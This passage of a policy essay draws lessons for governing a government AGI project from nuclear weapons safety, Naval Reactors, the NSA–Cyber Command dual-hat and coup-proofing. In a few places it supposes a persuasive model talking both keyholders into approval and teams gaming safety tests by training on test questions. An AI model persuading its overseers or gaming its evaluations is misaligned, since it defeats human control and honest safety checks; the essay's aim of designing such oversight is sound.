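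Other writers take a similar middle position. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It acknowledges that the proposals in these works are often criticized, but argues that an analogy can inform policy even when the technologies differ greatly. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) think that domestic governance is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, for both nuclear technology and AI.

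The most serious difficulty, raised in an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, is that nuclear security is ultimately about controlling people, while the project would also have to control a system that might outwit them. Locks and keyholders are designed for a weapon that has no influence over the people guarding it. Harris and Harris would forbid staff to query the model alone once it scored high enough on tests of persuasiveness. That is a sensible use of the two-person rule, although a very persuasive model might convince both people at once. At least one keyholder should therefore never talk to the model, and should decide from evidence that people have gathered without its help.

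## How well the military has looked after dangerous technology

Locks, codes and two-person teams protect a weapon only if people use them properly every day for decades. No American nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, which is a fair argument for trusting the armed forces with AGI. But a few accidents came very close, and some units have been much more careful than others. Air Force bomber units lost much of their nuclear discipline after the Cold War, while the Navy has run hundreds of reactors since the 1950s with an excellent safety record.

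The U.S. Air Force calls the combined safety, security and control of nuclear weapons "surety". Safety means that accidents don't set a weapon off, security means that nobody steals or loses one, and control means that nobody uses one without authority. Managing all three together makes sense because a measure that helps with one can harm another. If an AGI project let 50 more researchers examine its model, they might find a dangerous fault, but each of them would also have a chance to steal the weights.

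The Department of Defense wrote its nuclear surety standards in 1960 and did not substantively change them until a recent revision added cybersecurity, according to its *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*. AGI standards would need revising much sooner.

### Goldsboro and the dispute over safer warheads

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. The one that came closest to exploding was 260 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

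The crew had left both bombs set to "safe". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes what happened next, using a report by engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory. The breakup of the aircraft pulled out pins that a person would normally have to remove, which started the arming sequence. The first bomb came down by parachute and landed almost intact, and only its arming switch, still on "safe", prevented an explosion. The second bomb fell freely, so its main battery never started. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also happened to break the contacts inside.

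In 1969 the Sandia scientist Parker Jones wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe when a B-52 crashed at Goldsboro. Arms Control Wonk (2013) reports his finding that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed. The safeguards succeeded in that the last device worked, but designers include four so that they don't have to depend on one, and the same type of switch had failed in other incidents. Arms Control Wonk also notes that the Air Force kept flying armed bombers around the clock until another B-52 crashed in Greenland in 1968.

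Military leaders had been very confident before the accident. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs called the risk of accidental detonation a "negligible factor", and an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability "approaches zero". But a 1959 Sandia study, apparently by the physicist Carl Carlson, described safety as a matter of "playing percentages" as long as the weapons had to be ready for use. Carlson had trouble getting accident data from the armed services, and wanted the Pentagon to report every accident to the Atomic Energy Commission.

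The generals were right about some things. In the same month as Carlson's study, General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, called an accident "extremely remote". But he also proposed removing the cords that later pulled the pins out at Goldsboro, because he thought another arrangement would work better in operations.

The dispute continued for decades. In the mid-1970s, Sandia engineers found that they could not calculate how likely some weapons were to detonate in a fire or a crash. Senior officials answered that since no weapon had yet detonated accidentally, they could continue studies and improve the stockpile gradually. The engineers then named four weapons that needed attention on a "time urgent" basis. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations in principle in 1979, but the National Security Archive reports that the same four were still a concern when Sandia wrote its history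 of the subject in the 1980s.

By then the engineers had a better design, with a "strong link" that blocks electricity from the detonators unless it receives a unique signal, and a "weak link" that fails early in a fire and disables the weapon. The armed services were reluctant because refitting old weapons took money from new ones, and officers worried that an added safety device might stop a weapon from working in a war. Safer explosives are also heavier for the same effect, which is partly why the Navy did without them in its W88 submarine warhead.

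AGI managers could easily repeat the mistake officials made in their reply in the 1970s. If the chance of a disaster is 1 percent each year, there is still an 82 percent chance of getting through 20 years without one. The Sandia engineers understood this, but could only write studies and try to persuade people. An AGI project could give its safety engineers the power to withhold an unsafe model until someone fixes it.

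### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 carried 12 cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. The airmen who handled them at Minot believed that none of the missiles had a nuclear warhead, but six did. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, the missiles sat at Barksdale for nine hours before anyone noticed the warheads.

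The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) traces the error to a change of plan in which staff swapped one group of six missiles for another, but the crews' daily working documents still listed the old group. The crew that opened the storage building did not check the missiles properly. The towing crew, the crew chief and the aircrew should each have checked them again. An officer on the aircrew looked at only one group, which happened to have no warheads. All four checks failed because everyone thought the missiles were harmless. Keyholders who rely on the same mistaken summary could all approve a bad order in a similar way.

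Crews had also been taking shortcuts for years. The first check was supposed to take about 45 minutes, with no other work going on, but crews had started hitching up the trailer at the same time. Airmen had once used placards and orange cones to mark missiles without warheads, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force had stopped requiring a signed record of serial numbers at each handover of bomber weapons. Some airmen did not think "verify" meant they had to look. Each shortcut saved time. Nobody above the base reviewed the shortcuts properly, and inspectors failed to notice them.

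The board blamed a long decline in attention to the nuclear mission. In 1990 a two-star general on the Air Force headquarters staff worked mainly on nuclear forces, but by 2007 the most senior officer there who did so was a colonel. B-52 and weapons crews estimated that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission. Expert panels had warned about the decline since 1995. The board found much less change in the Navy's operating units and the Air Force's land-based missile units.

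An AGI project could easily neglect its older models, though probably not its newest. A model replaced two years earlier might still be able to design a dangerous virus after the best staff had moved on to its successor. Congress could require the project to guard every dangerous model equally well until it had destroyed all the copies.

### From thin inspections to perfect scores

Taiwan had ordered helicopter batteries, but in 2006 the Air Force sent it four nose assemblies from nuclear missiles, containing fuzes for the warheads. The Air Force did not recover them until March 2008. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had Admiral Kirkland Donald, who directed the Navy's reactor program, investigate. In June 2008, Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian secretary, Michael Wynne, and its top general, Michael Moseley.

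Gates also appointed the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management, led by James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. Its report *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008) describes an "unambiguous, dramatic, and unacceptable decline" in the Air Force's commitment to its nuclear work. The task force recommended a single command for bombers and missiles, and the Air Force created one in 2009.

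In Feaver's terms, Gates had detected a failure and punished it severely, and attention increased. General Larry Welch, who led the Defense Science Board's inquiry, had complained in February 2008 that the scope of inspections was "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that three years later the board found progress but recommended fewer inspections.

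In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom, a missile base in Montana, had been sharing answers to their monthly tests. Investigators had found this by chance during a drug inquiry. The Air Force suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews, for cheating or failing to report it. Most could probably have passed honestly. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders favored officers with perfect scores for promotion, and Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James concluded that this had created a climate of stress and fear. Nine officers in leadership posts lost their jobs, and the base's missile commander resigned.

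The Air Force had gone from checking too little to rewarding the wrong thing. In an AGI project, a director who promoted teams for perfect safety scores would probably get them, perhaps because the teams had trained the model on the test questions. It would be better to reward people for finding faults and have someone outside the team write the tests.

### Can good management prevent accidents?

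High reliability theory holds that good management can prevent most accidents even in very dangerous work. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at Berkeley developed it in the 1980s by studying organizations such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They thought these organizations did well for four reasons:

- Leaders put safety first.
- People and equipment have backups.
- Staff train constantly, share a strong safety culture and can act on a problem without waiting for permission.
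- The organization learns from mistakes and drills.

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people manage them. Their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, which he called interactive complexity. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A nuclear power plant has both properties, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because people can usually fix a mistake in one department before it affects the others.

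In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare the theories. He found many near misses, although the military's money, discipline and record without an accidental nuclear war should have made this an easy case for high reliability theory. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. A wiring fault at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm, and pilots in nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, thinking war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

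His account of the 1968 Greenland crash also shows how a backup can be dangerous. The B-52 was monitoring an early-warning radar so its crew could report whether a Soviet attack had destroyed the station. If one of its bombs had caused a nuclear explosion near the radar, commanders could have lost contact with both the station and the bomber, and might have concluded that the Soviet Union had attacked.

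Sagan judged that normal accident theory explained the evidence better. He also emphasized politics inside organizations, because people who run a dangerous system have reasons to play down near misses, which makes near misses harder to learn from. La Porte replied that his group had described how some organizations achieve unusual reliability and had never claimed that accidents were impossible. His reply is reasonable, because a near miss is evidence both that the danger was greater than leaders believed and that something stopped it. Sagan's cases therefore can't fully decide between the theories.

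An AGI project would probably have both of the properties Perrow considers dangerous, complex interactions and tight coupling. Thousands of copies of a model could interact in unexpected ways and act faster than people could follow. Such a system would be hard to simplify, but its coupling would be easier to loosen. For instance, the project could run the copies in separate groups and wait an hour before applying any change one group makes to another's software. A second AI could monitor the copies, but if it could also shut systems down, its mistakes would be a new source of accidents.

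### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the office that runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, is the best American example of the military handling a dangerous technology carefully. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) dates the office to 1948, when the Navy put Captain Hyman Rickover in charge of a new nuclear power branch. By 1949 he had reached an agreement to work for both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission. He led the program for more than 33 years and became an admiral.

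When Rickover retired in 1982, President Reagan preserved the arrangement in an executive order, which Congress later wrote into law. The director serves an eight-year term and holds posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department. PolicyRisk's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* explains that the director reports to the energy secretary through the head of the department's nuclear security agency, but can also go to the secretary directly. This makes it hard for a fleet commander who wants a ship at sea to silence a director who thinks its reactor is unsafe.

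The director is responsible for naval reactors from research to disposal. Headquarters engineers make all the major technical decisions on design, maintenance, operation and training, and keep representatives at laboratories and shipyards to monitor the work. Operators spend 24 weeks at nuclear power school and another 24 learning on a working reactor, then must qualify again on their ship. Rickover wanted them to understand what to do and why. The current director told the Senate in his *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026) that he still interviews hundreds of officer candidates himself, as Rickover did.

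Houston (2026), in *Access anywhere, anytime*, reports that the Navy has traveled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power. DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief* gives totals of 273 reactors and more than 7,700 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). The NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency, stated in the 2000s that the program had never had a reactor accident. Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender (2026), in *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships*, counted 69 submarines, 12 aircraft carriers and three training ships in operation at the end of 2025. They report that since 1971 the whole fleet and its bases have released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity a year near shore, which is less than the natural radioactivity in the harbor water that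 one submarine displaces.

### How much the record proves

If the true rate were one accident in 2,600 reactor-years, the chance of going 7,700 reactor-years without one would be about 5 percent. For a fleet of about 97 reactors, that rate would mean an accident every 27 years on average. An AGI project would have much less evidence. If it released five models a year for ten years without a disaster, the risk could still be as high as 6 percent per model.

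The record also depends on what counts as a reactor accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Investigators thought a leak had probably led to a reactor shutdown, which left the submarine without enough power to reach the surface. The shutdown protected the reactor but may have contributed to the deaths. The Navy later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

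Secrecy has sometimes hidden smaller failures. In 2008 the Navy disclosed that a submarine had leaked very slightly radioactive water for about two years before anyone noticed. In 2014 a sailor exposed cheating on qualification tests at the program's training site in South Carolina. The cheating had gone on for at least seven years. The Navy announced the problem within days and expelled at least 34 sailors.

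The program's security has also failed. Jonathan Toebbe, one of its engineers, smuggled out secret documents on submarine reactors a few pages at a time over several years. The FBI caught him in 2021 after the foreign government he had approached alerted it to his offer. A thief would not need years to take model weights, since one good opportunity would be enough.

A large reactor accident would be harder to hide than any of these, because other countries can measure radioactivity in their own harbors. Outsiders have also checked the program's claims. According to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (2026), the *Boston Globe* reported in 1978 that radiation workers at a naval shipyard were dying of leukemia at five times the expected rate. Congress ordered a study by a federal health institute,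 supervised by nine independent experts, which did not confirm the newspaper's claim. A later study, however, estimated that an average worker's dose raised the lifetime risk of dying of leukemia from 0.33 to 0.36 percent.

Near misses with AI might leave no trace outside the project's own computers, so foreign governments and journalists would have little to check. Congress would have to require the project to report near misses to outside inspectors, and protect staff who report their own mistakes.

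### What explains the success

Reactors are now a largely mature technology, and keeping them safe is mostly routine, but neither was true when Rickover started. Nobody had built a shipboard reactor, so he had contractors develop two designs, one cooled by water and the other by liquid metal. Both went to sea in the 1950s, and he dropped liquid metal when water proved better.

Other early military reactors did much worse. In January 1961, a small Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. Someone had pulled one control rod out too far, and the design let a single rod cause a disaster. The Soviet navy had several serious reactor accidents, including one on the submarine *K-19* later that year. These comparisons suggest that the design and management of Naval Reactors made a difference. They don't show which part of its approach mattered most, because Rickover introduced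 so much of it at once.

| Condition | In Naval Reactors | In an AGI project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility for the whole life of the technology | From research to disposal of used fuel | Easy to copy, if it includes old models |
| Long tenure | Eight-year term for the director | Easy to copy |
| Technical authority | Headquarters engineers make the major decisions | Congress could write it into law |
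| Operators who understand the system | Nearly a year of training before going to sea | Partly possible, since even developers can't fully explain a model's behavior |
| Comparing predictions with results | Engineers examine used reactor cores | Easy to copy, by keeping records of how each model behaved |
| Cautious design | Stable reactors that change slowly | Possible only if the project accepts slower progress |

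The last condition would be the hardest to meet. Engineers can use physics to predict fairly well how a new reactor will behave, and the reactor then does the same job for decades. The Navy began designing the reactor for its next missile submarine in 2010 and plans its first patrol for 2031. An AGI project in a race with China might replace its main model every few months, before its staff had learned much about the previous one.

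Long tenure also has a practical weakness. Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors* reports that Houston waited about six months for confirmation because one senator was blocking all military promotions over an unrelated policy. A project would need a qualified deputy who could take over during such a delay.

### The price of an independent director

The independence that let Rickover insist on safety also made him hard to supervise. After the Navy twice passed him over for promotion, his supporters in Congress pressed it to make him an admiral in 1953, and he relied on Congress for protection for most of his career. In 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting gifts from General Dynamics, a contractor whose work he had overseen.

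An AGI director with an eight-year term and the best experts in the country could be as hard to overrule as Rickover was. Civilians could tolerate that partly because his authority covered only the ship's reactor. He had no say in where a submarine went or whether it fired its missiles.

The project could divide authority in a similar way. A technical director appointed for a long term could stop unsafe training or use, but could not order anyone to use the model. Elected leaders and their appointees would decide what to use it for. As with Huntington's division of labor, the two roles would overlap. Here the overlap would be in training, so outside reviewers would also need to check that work.

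## One commander for two agencies: the NSA and US Cyber Command

Since 2010, the director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, has also commanded US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations on computer networks. This is called a dual-hat arrangement. Rickover also held two posts, but he never commanded the ships that used his reactors, whereas the NSA's director commands people who use what the agency finds. An AGI project could similarly put one officer in charge of both developing the model and using it in operations.

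### Two jobs under two laws

Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009. It started with staff and equipment from the NSA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), and both are headquartered at Fort Meade, Maryland. Sharing a leader with the NSA was meant to help the new command get established.

The NSA collects intelligence under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, while Cyber Command operates under Title 10, which covers the armed forces. The U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* (2022) makes the command responsible for military cyberspace operations. The statute does not authorize any activity that, if carried out as an intelligence activity, the Pentagon would have to report to the congressional intelligence committees. A civilian adviser to the defense secretary supervises the command's administration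 and readiness but has no authority over its operations.

Cyber espionage and cyberattacks often begin in the same way. Someone who wants to read a foreign ministry's email and someone who wants to wipe its servers both have to break in first. Axios' *How firing the NSA leader could lead to Cyber Command's split* (2025) notes that the NSA and Cyber Command typically need the same intelligence.

### Listening or attacking

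Suppose the NSA has spent two years reading messages on an enemy's air defense network through a software flaw. Cyber Command could use the same flaw to shut the network down before an air raid, but the enemy would probably then find and fix the flaw, and the NSA would lose its source.

If the two agencies had separate heads, the NSA's director could object and the defense secretary would hear both sides. A single head who knows the drawbacks of each option well can settle the matter quickly, but the secretary might never learn that there was a choice. Civilians lose what Feaver calls a fire alarm, because neither agency has a leader with a reason to complain about the other.

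The government could also tell the software's maker about the flaw, which would protect Americans who use the same product. The President's Review Group, a five-member panel that examined the NSA in 2013 after Edward Snowden's leaks, worried about this choice in particular. The military could once repair its own equipment in secret, but it now shares commercial software with millions of civilians, and sending them all a repair would alert the enemy too. Staff who had found a way into a system might therefore resist fixing it. The panel wanted the National Security Council's staff to run a regular review of such flaws with several departments. That would relieve the NSA's director of one of the hardest conflicts, even if the same officer still led both the NSA and Cyber Command.

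### Attempts to end the arrangement

The President's Review Group also recommended separate heads for the NSA and Cyber Command, Senate confirmation of the NSA director, and serious consideration of a civilian as the next director. It pointed out that military doctrine does not normally put the intelligence staff in charge of combat. But according to SecurityWeek, the White House had decided to keep a single head before the panel delivered its report.

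By 2016 the Obama administration had changed its mind. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?*, Defense Secretary Ash Carter and the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, wanted to separate the two, and Senator John McCain vowed to stop them. Congress took McCain's side in the defense act for 2017. According to a White House signing statement (2016), the act barred the defense secretary from ending the arrangement unless he and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs jointly certified the change. ExecutiveGov reports that they had to certify that a split would not reduce Cyber Command's performance, and that Obama objected to these "unnecessary and bureaucratic" conditions. Congress also required each body to have its own command systems and adequate tools, and Cyber Command to be able to develop or buy what it needed by itself,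 according to MeriTalk.

Clapper told senators that the country should end the arrangement "which I helped design", in testimony that Strategic Study India (2017) reproduces. President Trump asked for a plan on the relationship between the two agencies in August 2017, but one person still held both jobs when his first administration ended. Axios' *Lawmakers force NSA and Cyber Command to weigh divorce* (2022) reports that the jobs were nearly split twice during that term.

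The Biden administration then had General Joseph Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, lead a four-member review. The Record's *Review of NSA, Cyber Command leadership structure ends without official recommendation* cites people familiar with the review who said that the group had no mandate to recommend anything, though its members agreed that the benefits of a single commander outweighed the drawbacks. General Timothy Haugh, who later held both jobs, made the review sound more conclusive when he told Congress that it had "concluded" that separate leaders would make protecting the country "more costly and less decisive".

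Gavin Wilde, a former NSA official, complained that the review had let generals "grade their own homework". His complaint has some merit, since the best-known defenders of the arrangement are the officers who have held both jobs. But Clapper, who wanted a split, was also a retired general, and he was no more neutral than those officers because he had led the intelligence agencies. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could order a study from outside the Pentagon and the intelligence director's office, which seems the obvious remedy.

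After the 2024 election, advisers to Trump prepared another plan to separate the jobs, according to The Record's *Unfinished business for Trump*. Officials dropped it in 2025. They believed dissolving the arrangement would take up to three years and putting the organizations back together another three, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*. That December, Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the Cyber Command chief's responsibilities. The Record interprets this as preserving the dual-hat in *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*.

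### The arrangement in 2025 and 2026

On April 4, 2025, the Pentagon announced that Haugh no longer held either post. The administration also removed Wendy Noble, the NSA's civilian deputy. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist, claimed credit for Haugh's dismissal. Lieutenant General William Hartman became acting head of both organizations. General Joshua Rudd, who had spent decades in special forces, took over on March 20, 2026. A president is entitled to fire a general, but this dismissal left both an intelligence agency and a combatant command without a permanent leader for almost a year.

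Rudd defends the dual-hat much as his predecessors did. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), he told senators that it lets him make decisions "at the speed of war". In September he began to reorganize the NSA around five "mission centers", for China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the aim is to get intelligence to the battlefield faster. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gave October as the expected start, and the centers should be fully working by January 2027. It is unclear how the change will affect Cyber Command.

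The NSA's last restructuring on this scale, about a decade ago, tried to merge its offensive and defensive staff. The 2013 panel had recommended nearly the opposite, moving the defensive staff into a separate agency. Current and former officials told Matishak that the merger had failed and caused confusion. Their account is evidence against the idea that putting two missions together makes them cooperate, though it doesn't prove that the panel's plan would have worked.

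Cyber Command also raised its budget request for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in fiscal 2027. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*, quotes an official who said that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing". A new chief AI officer, Ronzelle Green, has to bring these separate projects together.

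Under the executive order of June 2, 2026, Rudd, as the NSA's director, also decides which companies' models are "covered frontier models". So the officer who judges which models are most capable of dangerous hacking also commands the force with the most obvious use for them. The order does not entitle Cyber Command to use those models, but it makes the separation between testing and use depend partly on one person's conduct.

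Civilian posts have been merging as well. Jay Clayton became director of national intelligence in August 2026, and Trump then put him in charge of a White House "Super Intelligence Force" that coordinates the government's dealings with AI (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*). In November Clayton also became acting national cyber director and will serve until the Senate confirms Kirsten Davies (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*). For now, he advises the president both as intelligence chief, with reasons to keep a software flaw secret, and as cyber director, with reasons to get it fixed.

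### Is unity worth it?

Supporters mostly argue that a single commander can act faster. General Paul Nakasone, who held both jobs from 2018 to 2024 and now sits on OpenAI's board, has cited figures showing that intruders needed hours to move from one computer to the rest of a network in 2018, but an average of 29 minutes by 2025 (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*). But no general could personally approve a response to every intrusion in that time, whether he ran one agency or both. Staff need standing orders, which a president can issue without putting both agencies under one commander. In 2018 Trump reportedly sped up cyber operations by delegating some decisions to the defense secretary.

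A single commander probably helps more with operations that take days or weeks to plan, because one person can move staff and tools between the two organizations without negotiating. Nakasone gives the example of a small team that Cyber Command sent to Ukraine before Russia's 2022 invasion. The team shared what it learned with both organizations. But the NSA also supported American commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan, and its director did not command those wars. Two organizations can work closely together without sharing a commander, though a superior may have to settle more of their disputes.

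Critics think the two jobs are too much for one person. Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026) reports that Rudd concentrated on the NSA in his first months, after it had lost nearly 2,000 staff. Cyber Command's AI projects were meanwhile scattered. This is weak evidence for the critics' view, since any new director would have had to address the staff losses, and the projects were growing before he arrived.

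DefenseScoop describes another objection, that open military operations could clash with the NSA's need for secrecy. In January 2026, Cyber Command took part in the mission to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The NSA has to be careful about helping with such a conspicuous operation.

The case for civilian leadership is stronger now than in 2013. The panel argued that decisions about the NSA were no longer purely military because the agency now worked on the same phones and networks that ordinary Americans use. Decisions about AI models are not purely military either, because hospitals and schools use them as well as armies. Civilian leadership would make it easier for a president to appoint someone whose career has not depended on the armed forces, though it would not guarantee civilian control.

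### One officer for an AGI model

In an AGI project, a dual-hatted officer would run the laboratory that trains the model and command the forces that use it. When users found a fault, the engineers could start fixing it the same day. The officer would also decide how to divide computing power between the next model and current operations, so the laboratory and the forces would not argue over it. The weights should be easier to guard because fewer organizations would hold them.

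Holding both jobs would become a problem when they conflicted. Suppose testers discover that the model attacks the wrong network in one of every 500 operations, and that a repair will take two weeks. If the forces keep running 1,000 operations a week, they should expect about four wrong attacks before the repair is ready. In a war that might be a reasonable risk, especially if pausing would lead to deaths. But the officer would be judging the laboratory's warning while under pressure to win, and would not have to tell anyone outside about it.

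The 2013 panel observed that senior managers notice successful break-ins more than steady defensive work. Testing an AGI model would have the same disadvantage, because a tester who prevents a disaster has nothing to show for it, while an operation that blinds an enemy's radar wins promotions. Over several years, a commander in charge of both operations and testing would probably move good people and computing power away from testing without ever deciding to neglect it.

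| Arrangement | Who settles a dispute over a fault | What civilians learn | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One officer heads both | The officer, within minutes | Perhaps nothing | Operations may crowd out testing |
| Two officers, one for each | The defense secretary | Both sides of the argument | Slower, and both heads depend on the military for promotion |
| A civilian developer serves a military user | The president, or someone the president names | Both sides, from two departments | Slowest, and the developer may not understand what the user needs |

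A small version of the third arrangement already exists inside the Pentagon. Under a program called Constellation, DARPA develops cyber technology and Cyber Command puts it to use. Rudd says the program helps prototypes cross the "valley of death", the gap where many promising ones fail to reach the people who need them. That gap is a drawback of separating developers from users, and it would be wider between two departments.

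A civilian developer still seems the best choice for AGI, because the commander does not need to own the laboratory to act quickly. The developer could approve a version of the model in advance, with limits on what it may attack, and the commander could use it within those limits without asking again. Some of the developer's engineers could work alongside the forces so fault reports reached the laboratory within hours. If the developer wanted to withdraw a version and the commander objected, the president's representative would have a day to decide, and until then the model would do only defensive work.

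This would work badly if an enemy changed its methods so fast that every approved version of the model was out of date within days. The government might then have to let the commander order changes to the model directly, at least for a while.

The history of the NSA and Cyber Command shows that such temporary measures can be hard to undo. The two bodies shared a leader so that the new command could get started, and fifteen years later officials thought that separating them would take six years. In 2016 Congress required those who wanted a split to prove that it would do no harm. For an AGI project, Congress could instead put the burden on those who want a merger, by keeping development and operational command separate from the start and having any merger expire after 90 days unless Congress votes to extend it.

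## Dividing force among rivals to prevent a coup

Rulers who fear their own army often build a second armed force that can stop the first from overthrowing them. This goes further than giving the NSA and Cyber Command separate heads, since each head could complain about the other to the defense secretary, but nobody would expect them to fight. An AGI project could similarly have two laboratories, each able to resist the other. Among armies, a second force seems to make coups less likely to succeed, but creating one can provoke a coup attempt, and having one can turn a coup into a civil war. This method might also stop working once AI does the soldiers' jobs.

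### Coups and counterweights

The political scientist Erica De Bruin defines a coup attempt as "illegal and overt actions intended to seize executive authority" by people inside the regime, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded.

Coup-proofing is whatever a regime does to prevent a military coup. In *Coup-Proofing*, Quinlivan (1999) found five elements common to the practice in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria. Their rulers gave sensitive posts to relatives and members of trusted ethnic or religious groups, built a second army, and had several security agencies watch the military and one another. They also encouraged expertise in the regular military and funded these measures. Counterbalancing is the part of coup-proofing that sets separate armed organizations against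 each other so that none can seize power alone.

A constitution that separates powers divides legal authority among a legislature, an executive and courts, which works as long as people obey the law. Counterbalancing instead divides armed force, in case somebody stops obeying the law. It also usually protects only the ruler. Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard could stop the Iraqi army from removing him, but no Iraqi court could have used the Guard to restrain him.

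### Why officers join a coup

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh explains coups as coordination games, in which each player wants to do what the others do. Singh used data on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Officers caught up in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, they struggle to tell which side that is, and guessing wrong is extremely dangerous.

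Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. They might announce on the radio that the whole army supports them, and if enough officers believe the claim and join, it becomes true. Singh also found that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, perhaps because a general's announcement is easier to believe than a sergeant's.

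A counterweight changes what some of these officers stand to gain. In an invented example, a regular colonel and the commander of a presidential guard each decide whether to join a coup, with these payoffs:

| Choice | If the coup succeeds | If the coup fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colonel joins | +2 | −10 |
| Colonel stays loyal | −6 | 0 |
| Guard commander joins | −6 | −10 |
| Guard commander stays loyal | −8 | 0 |

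The colonel does better by joining if the coup has more than a 56 percent chance of success. The guard commander does better by joining only if the chance is above 83 percent, because the new rulers would probably disband the guard even if it had helped them. The guard's likely resistance can also keep the colonel loyal, for example if the prospect of a fight with the guard lowers the colonel's estimate of the coup's chances from 65 percent to 50.

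De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, concludes from case studies of 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed, that counterbalancing works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. A second force could also make plotting harder, since officers from separate forces rarely meet.

### How well counterbalancing works

Dividing force among rivals seems to have worked well in Quinlivan's three countries. Officers attempted 55 coups in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Then Hafez al-Asad took power and was still ruling when Quinlivan wrote in 1999, as was Saddam Hussein in Iraq. Both had survived military defeats. An invasion later removed Saddam, and rebels overthrew Asad's son in 2024, so neither regime fell to a coup.

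A counterweight doesn't have to match the army in size. In the late 1990s Iraq had 18 regular divisions and six Republican Guard divisions, while Syria had nine regular divisions and two in its parallel forces. Quinlivan argues that such a force has to be big and loyal enough to fight near the places a coup must capture. It should have the same kind of equipment as the army, report to the ruler through a separate chain of command, and believe it could win. Saudi Arabia placed its National Guard between the capital and the army's bases near the borders.

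These cases can't show how much counterbalancing helped, because Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived. He mentions other reasons coups became less popular in leading Arab countries, including officers' loss of prestige after military defeats.

In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), Jonathan Powell used a global sample from 1961 to 2000 and a two-stage statistical model to examine separately whether anyone attempted a coup and whether the attempt succeeded. The separation is useful because a strong guard might deter weak plots, so that the attempts that still happen are unusually well prepared. Powell concluded that counterbalancing and "spoiling" the military with resources were both effective deterrents, and that the characteristics of the military mattered far more than the economy. In *Trading Coups for Civil War* (2014), he described the result as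 fewer attempts and a lower chance of success.

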